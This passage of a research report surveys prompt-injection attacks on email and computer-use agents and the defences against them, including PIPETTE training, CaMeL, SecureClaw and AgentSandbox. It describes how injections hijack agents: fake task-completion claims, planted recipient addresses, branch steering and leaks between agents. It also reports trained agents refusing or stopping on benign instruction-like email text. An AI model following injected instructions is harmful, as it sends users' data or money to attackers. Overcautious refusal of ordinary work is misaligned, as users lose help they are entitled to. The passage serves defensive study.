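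OpenAI's published figures are harder to compare. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The card gave a robustness score instead of an attack success rate. OpenAI has since released newer models.

### More attacks, weaker agent

Developers often measure an attack program by how many working injections it finds. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this count predicts how much an agent gains from training. They ran two attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice cases from AgentDyn. PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the cases and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and produced 4,282.

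The team used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each set. It then tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks that neither had faced in training. One was ChatInject, a fixed attack that imitates the markers around chat messages. The others were TAP and a genetic search, which alters and combines earlier injections over up to 248 attempts. The copy trained on PISmith's larger set had a success rate of 47.5% against its strongest attack, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's set.

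The table shows the same measure for two models and two training methods. PIPETTE is the team's own attack program.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
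| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's set was larger for both models but produced a weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. Only the first gap is large (19 cases against 11). The other three are one or two cases, and one of them favours PISmith. The results are good evidence that a larger set doesn't guarantee a stronger agent, but not that it usually produces a weaker one.

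He et al. think the main problem is that trained attack programs tend to repeat one trick. If thousands of injections claim that the user's task is finished, the assistant learns to resist only that trick, or perhaps only the wordings it has seen. RL-Hammer and PISmith give attackers a bonus for variety, but this doesn't prevent the problem because the bonus is based on differences in text rather than strategy.

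### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE gives its attacking model an extra reward for finding new strategies. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent. The program turns these descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then finds a set of 32 basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce them. For each new injection, another model rates how fully the known strategies explain it. The extra reward is

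*r* = *S* × (1 − *E*),

where *S* is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails, and *E* is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the program has already found many injections that tell the email assistant its task is finished. Another injection like these might have an *E* of 0.95 and earn an extra reward of only 0.05. An injection that instead presents the theft as an unfinished item on the office's to-do list might have an *E* of 0.25 and earn 0.75. An injection that fails earns nothing, however original it is.

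Every 25 training steps, the program updates its list of strategies, keeping the old ones and adding injections that they explain poorly. The attacking model could keep collecting the reward for one new trick if the list were fixed, or return to old tricks if the list were based only on recent attacks.

Agents trained on PIPETTE's injections were the hardest to hijack in all four comparisons. But PIPETTE also found the most injections, with 8,299 against Qwen and 2,112 against Llama, so the improvement may not be due to variety alone. By the team's measure, PIPETTE's strategies explained unseen ChatInject attacks much better than RL-Hammer's did, scoring about 0.60 on Qwen compared with about 0.20. However, the same grading model provided both this measure and the training reward, and the team had not checked the model's ratings against human judgements.

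Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that customers ask vendors how many distinct techniques their testing covered. Customers should also ask how well the agent resisted hundreds of attack attempts and how often it still finished its work.

### Agents that abandon the task

An agent can avoid many attacks by doing less, so He and colleagues measured how many of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks each agent completed after training on the RL-Hammer and PISmith sets.

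| Model | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.9% | 54.6% and 60.8% | 49.5% and 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 29.9% and 25.8% | 15.5% and 16.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the best protection against attacks, but the Llama agent then completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as before. Some of its resistance may reflect that it was less able to do anything. He et al. suggest that such agents may learn to refuse or stop whenever data contains something that looks like an instruction. Office email is full of such text, so a colleague's "please send the figures by noon" might stop the assistant from summarising the inbox.

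Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finishing its task, but a single score for the whole task gives the agent little guidance. If an assistant ignores an injection but stops before writing the summary it was asked for, it earns 0, the same score it would get for sending invoices to the attacker.

PIPETTE adds a score for each token the agent writes. During training, the developer knows which text is planted, so the program can calculate how likely the agent would be to write a token *y* after an instruction to ignore that text, and after an instruction to follow it:

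*r*(*y*) = log [*P*(*y* | ignore) / *P*(*y* | follow)].

A token that is more likely after the first instruction gets a positive score. For the email assistant, words that belong in the summary would tend to score above zero, and the attacker's address below it. Training can then discourage the harmful step without discouraging the useful work.

### A check before each action

PIPETTE also trains the agent to make two checks before it acts. The agent first looks in the latest tool result for instructions or other attempts to change its task. It then confirms that every planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. Data can provide details for that goal but cannot add a new one. The agent learns this routine from examples it wrote itself, and a judge model then rewards it for following the routine during reinforcement learning.

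The average success rate of five kinds of fixed attack not used in training fell from 33.3% to 0.48% on Qwen and from 13.5% to 0.43% on Llama, with 420 AgentDojo cases for each kind. The trained Qwen agent completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks and the trained Llama agent completed 41.2%, both slightly more than the original agents. Training on AgentDyn may have made AgentDojo easier, because the two benchmarks share some tools and have similar attack goals.

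Tests with parts of the method removed from the Qwen agent showed that the checks improved task completion more than security. Ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's injections alone cut ChatInject's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the checks lowered it only to 2.4%, but raised the share of attacked tasks the agent completed from 45.5% to 56.9%. Adding the token scores as well brought these figures to 1.4% and 58.1%.

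Attackers succeeded more often when they could make about 250 attempts at each case. The table compares PIPETTE with two other trained defences, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD, and with a baseline that has no added defence. AgentDojo's own checks determined whether an attack had succeeded.

| Model | Defence | TAP's ASR | Genetic search's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
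| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Its original training only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

These are large improvements on difficult cases. The team chose 40 cases in which fixed attacks had already worked on an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary use. With so few cases, the highest rate, 4 successes in 40, is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 24%. Training also made the Qwen3.6-27B agent less able to finish users' tasks under attack. It completed 87.5% to 90% of them, compared with 97.5% before training.

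The attackers had the advantage of seeing every tool call and result. But they ran on a model with only four billion parameters and had no instructions about PIPETTE. They could adjust to the agent's behaviour, but they didn't know which checks it performed. Knowing the checks could matter, as it did in the attacks on MELON.

He and colleagues also ran the hardening cycle only once. A second round might expose weaknesses that appeared during training, but the attack program might succeed too rarely against the hardened agent to learn. Training the attack program on a series of increasingly difficult targets, as *Climbing the Hill* did, could help.

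More training may not help when the attacker plants a false fact instead of an instruction, for example by replacing the accountant's address with their own. PIPETTE's second check allows data to supply such details, so the agent could follow its training correctly and still send the invoices to the attacker.

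## Restricting what an injected instruction can do

Training an agent to ignore instructions isn't enough if a planted message can replace the accountant's address with the attacker's. Some defences therefore assume that the model will sometimes be fooled, and use ordinary software to limit what it can do next. The evidence below comes from agents with tools, mostly in simulated environments.

If software makes an attacker's intended action impossible, neither more attempts nor better wording will help. This guarantee covers only the actions the software actually prevents.

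### Planning before reading

Suppose an employee tells the email assistant, "Send last month's invoices to our accountant. Her address is in her last email." An ordinary assistant would read the email and then decide what to do. The Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, splits the work between two models. A privileged model receives the employee's request but none of the mail, and writes the plan. A quarantined model reads the email and extracts the address, but it has no tools.

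If the email also contains a hidden instruction to delete files, the assistant won't delete them, because the plan has no deletion step and the quarantined model can't add one. But the attacker could still get the quarantined model to return his own address, and the assistant would send him the invoices.

Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025 to close this gap. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their labels.

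| Step in the plan | What carries it out | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the accountant's last email | Mail tool | From an outside sender |
| Find the address in it | Quarantined model | Derived from that email |
| Fetch last month's invoices | File tool | Private to the company |
| Send the invoices to the address | Mail tool, if the policy allows | None |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call, its settings and their labels, then allows or denies the call. The company might let the assistant send private files only to addresses on a trusted list, and require the employee's approval for any other address. The assistant would then have to ask before sending a file to the attacker's address or to a new address for the accountant, since neither is on the list.

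### CaMeL on AgentDojo

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original tests on AgentDojo. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document, and the attacker had changed the document. According to its developers, CaMeL is not meant to stop this. In the other, the agent only quoted a hotel review containing the text that AgentDojo was checking for.

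Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without its policies. They ran 16 ordinary tasks three times each and, for the attacks, counted only the runs that finished.

| Model | Policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
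| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Separating planning from reading stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Two of these attacks still succeeded with the policies off. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly, so the planner wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file named.

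The policies stopped the remaining attacks but roughly halved the number of completed tasks. The size of that drop is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks. Garby and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with their own agent, Randori, whose planner can mark in advance which untrusted data a sensitive action may use. Randori completed 36 of 48 tasks on GPT-5.2, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models, both using versions of the altered payment document. Removing the planner's ability to make exceptions blocked that attack but also prevented some legitimate tasks from being completed, because checking only where text came from can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one.

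### Fewer powers and the Rule of Two

A company can get some of this protection without building an interpreter by following the principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires. An assistant that only summarises mail, for example, doesn't need a tool for sending it. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper that openly acknowledges that such limits reduce what agents can do, since its patterns work by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

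Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a test. In any one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The email assistant has all three, so the company has to restrict one.

| What the company restricts | Effect on the email assistant | What it costs |
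|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | It ignores new customers |
| Private data | It works without access to the real mailbox | It can't summarise the user's mail |
| External actions | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | Someone has to approve other messages |

Of these options, only restricting external actions leaves the assistant very useful. Meta gives no test results for the rule and warns that it should supplement other security measures. A trusted sender can also forward a stranger's text or lose control of their account.

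### Checks at the tool

Another approach is to let the agent propose an action but not carry it out. In Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, a separate program called the executor is the only component that can send an email or change a record. The agent submits a request, trusted software adds the user's identity and the session, and a policy engine approves or denies the complete request. The approval is tied to a code,

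*h* = HMAC(*k*, request),

where HMAC is a standard function for detecting changes to a message and *k* is a secret key that the agent never sees. The executor recalculates *h* before acting. If the agent changes even one letter of the accountant's address after approval, the codes don't match and the executor refuses.

SecureClaw also keeps private text away from the agent where possible. For example, the agent might receive an invoice's reference number and a short summary, and the executor would fetch the file only when sending it.

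On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, SecureClaw reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.64%, or about 4 attacks in 629. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. Some attacks can still succeed because an exact match proves only that the policy approved the request, and a loose policy may approve a request with the wrong recipient.

### AgentSandbox: security against usefulness

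*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, which combines several of these limits. A persistent agent keeps the user's personal details and never deals with outsiders. For each task, it creates a temporary agent that receives only the details the task needs and disappears afterwards. A firewall checks everything that passes between the temporary agent and outside services, and a filter checks the result before the persistent agent sees it.

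If a user asks for a trip to Paris, for example, the temporary agent might need her travel dates but not her social security number. Even if a malicious hotel service tricked the agent, the service wouldn't get the number.

The main test used GPT-4o and AgentDojo's four sets of tasks. The table averages the results across those sets.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack | ASR |
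|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.7% | 68.3% | 27.3% |
| Removing tools the task doesn't need | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| Injection detector | 36.6% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

AgentSandbox had the lowest attack success rate and reduced ordinary usefulness by less than two percentage points on average. The reduction was larger on the office tasks, which are closest to the email assistant's work. Completion on those tasks fell from 77.5% to 70%, while attack success fell from 26.7% to 0.8%.

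These results come from one fixed attack, and fixed attacks have made other defences look much stronger than they were. AgentSandbox also relies partly on models to decide what to share, following policies it refines by trial and error. An automated search might find text that gets past those models, so each attempt has a low but nonzero chance of success.

### Harm through permitted actions

The attacker can still influence choices within a fixed plan. If the employee tells the assistant to forward urgent complaints to her manager, the plan needs a step that decides whether a message is urgent. The attacker can get a message forwarded by making it seem urgent.

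This matters more for agents that operate a screen, because their plans need many such choices. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for these agents and calls the problem branch steering. The agents' plans often include a step to close any cookie notice. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, so the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model to check, but versions of the attack got past both.

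Policies are harder to apply to computer-use agents because a click has no fixed meaning, whereas a call to a mail tool specifies a recipient. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, which checks the web requests and tool calls that result from the agent's actions. COBRA can distinguish permitted from forbidden operations on the same site, but checking the meaning of free text inside a valid request remains an open problem.

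False answers are another harm that these restrictions allow. If a planted message claims that a supplier has changed its bank account, the assistant may repeat this when it summarises the employee's mail, and she may then pay the attacker herself. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output and CaMeL's trust in the user's first request among the gaps in its protection. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into that request, the text goes directly to the planner.

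### Errors in the enforcement

The guarantee of a zero chance also depends on the software working correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can fail to label private information. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "low" and changes it to "high" if an account balance exceeds some limit. CaMeL labels the variable as private only if the change happens. Otherwise the variable stays "low" and has no label, although it reveals that the balance doesn't exceed the limit. An outsider can't write the plan, so he could exploit this flaw only if the plan happened to contain this pattern.

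The labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no extra policies. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The coordinator put a summary of the database into its instructions to the messaging agent, and these included an injection from the database. The messaging agent treated the whole text as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

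Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, 949 attacks were run on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the attacks were not a hard test for the newest models. The 0.2% is still informative because all the attacks that succeeded in that setup used the gap between agents.

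### Users who approve everything

Many of these designs leave the decision to the user when the software can't make it, so an attacker can also use repeated attempts to find a careless person. If employees wrongly approve 2% of his requests and he reaches 100 employees once each, the chance that at least one approves is about 87%, assuming they decide independently.

Willison points out that people who constantly see approval requests may start accepting all of them. Strict policies make this worse because they interrupt more legitimate work. An approval request is also useful only if it includes the details the employee needs to judge the action. For example, "Send 12 invoices to an address that appeared in an outside message?" is much more informative than "Send this email?"

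### What the restrictions cost

The drop in task completion varies widely. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Better models seem to write plans that cover more of what can happen. But these tests used no policies, and policies caused the largest losses in the banking tests.

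These restrictions reduce task completion more in screen-based work. Foerster and colleagues tested their version of CaMeL on 109 tasks that an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection. With CaMeL, the agent completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. Allowing five attempts is generous, because somebody has to recognise which one worked, and a failed attempt may already have changed something.

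Their design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, a rough measure of the added expense and delay. A similar system, Fides, used 29.6 times as many because it calls the planner again at every step.

CaMeL can also waste time by discovering a policy violation only at the end of a long task. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole plan before any tool runs. One of their rules is

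always (send money ⇒ neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data).

If any path through the plan breaks the rule, the checker reports that path and the planner can try again. The checker treats every loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

Developers also have to write a policy for each sensitive tool and keep the list of trusted recipients current. Each tool's description must specify the exact format of its results, because the planner writes code to handle them before seeing any. Plans for screen-based agents are much longer, averaging 213 lines of code compared with 52 on AgentDojo.

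### Adoption by late 2026

Large companies now recommend limits of this kind, but there is little public evidence of how many organisations enforce them. OpenAI's August 2026 guide, *Agent security in the enterprise*, warns that a valid login doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorised to take, and advises customers' security teams to keep the agent's tasks within permitted bounds.

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar reports that businesses are already deploying agents that combine private data, untrusted content and external communication. Under Meta's Rule of Two, such agents should not work unsupervised. Meta expects some popular uses to fit the rule badly, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve each step.

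The work on CaMeL published in 2026 consists mainly of research prototypes and benchmark tests. Researchers have extended the design to screens and groups of agents, but their work doesn't establish that any widely used email assistant uses CaMeL.
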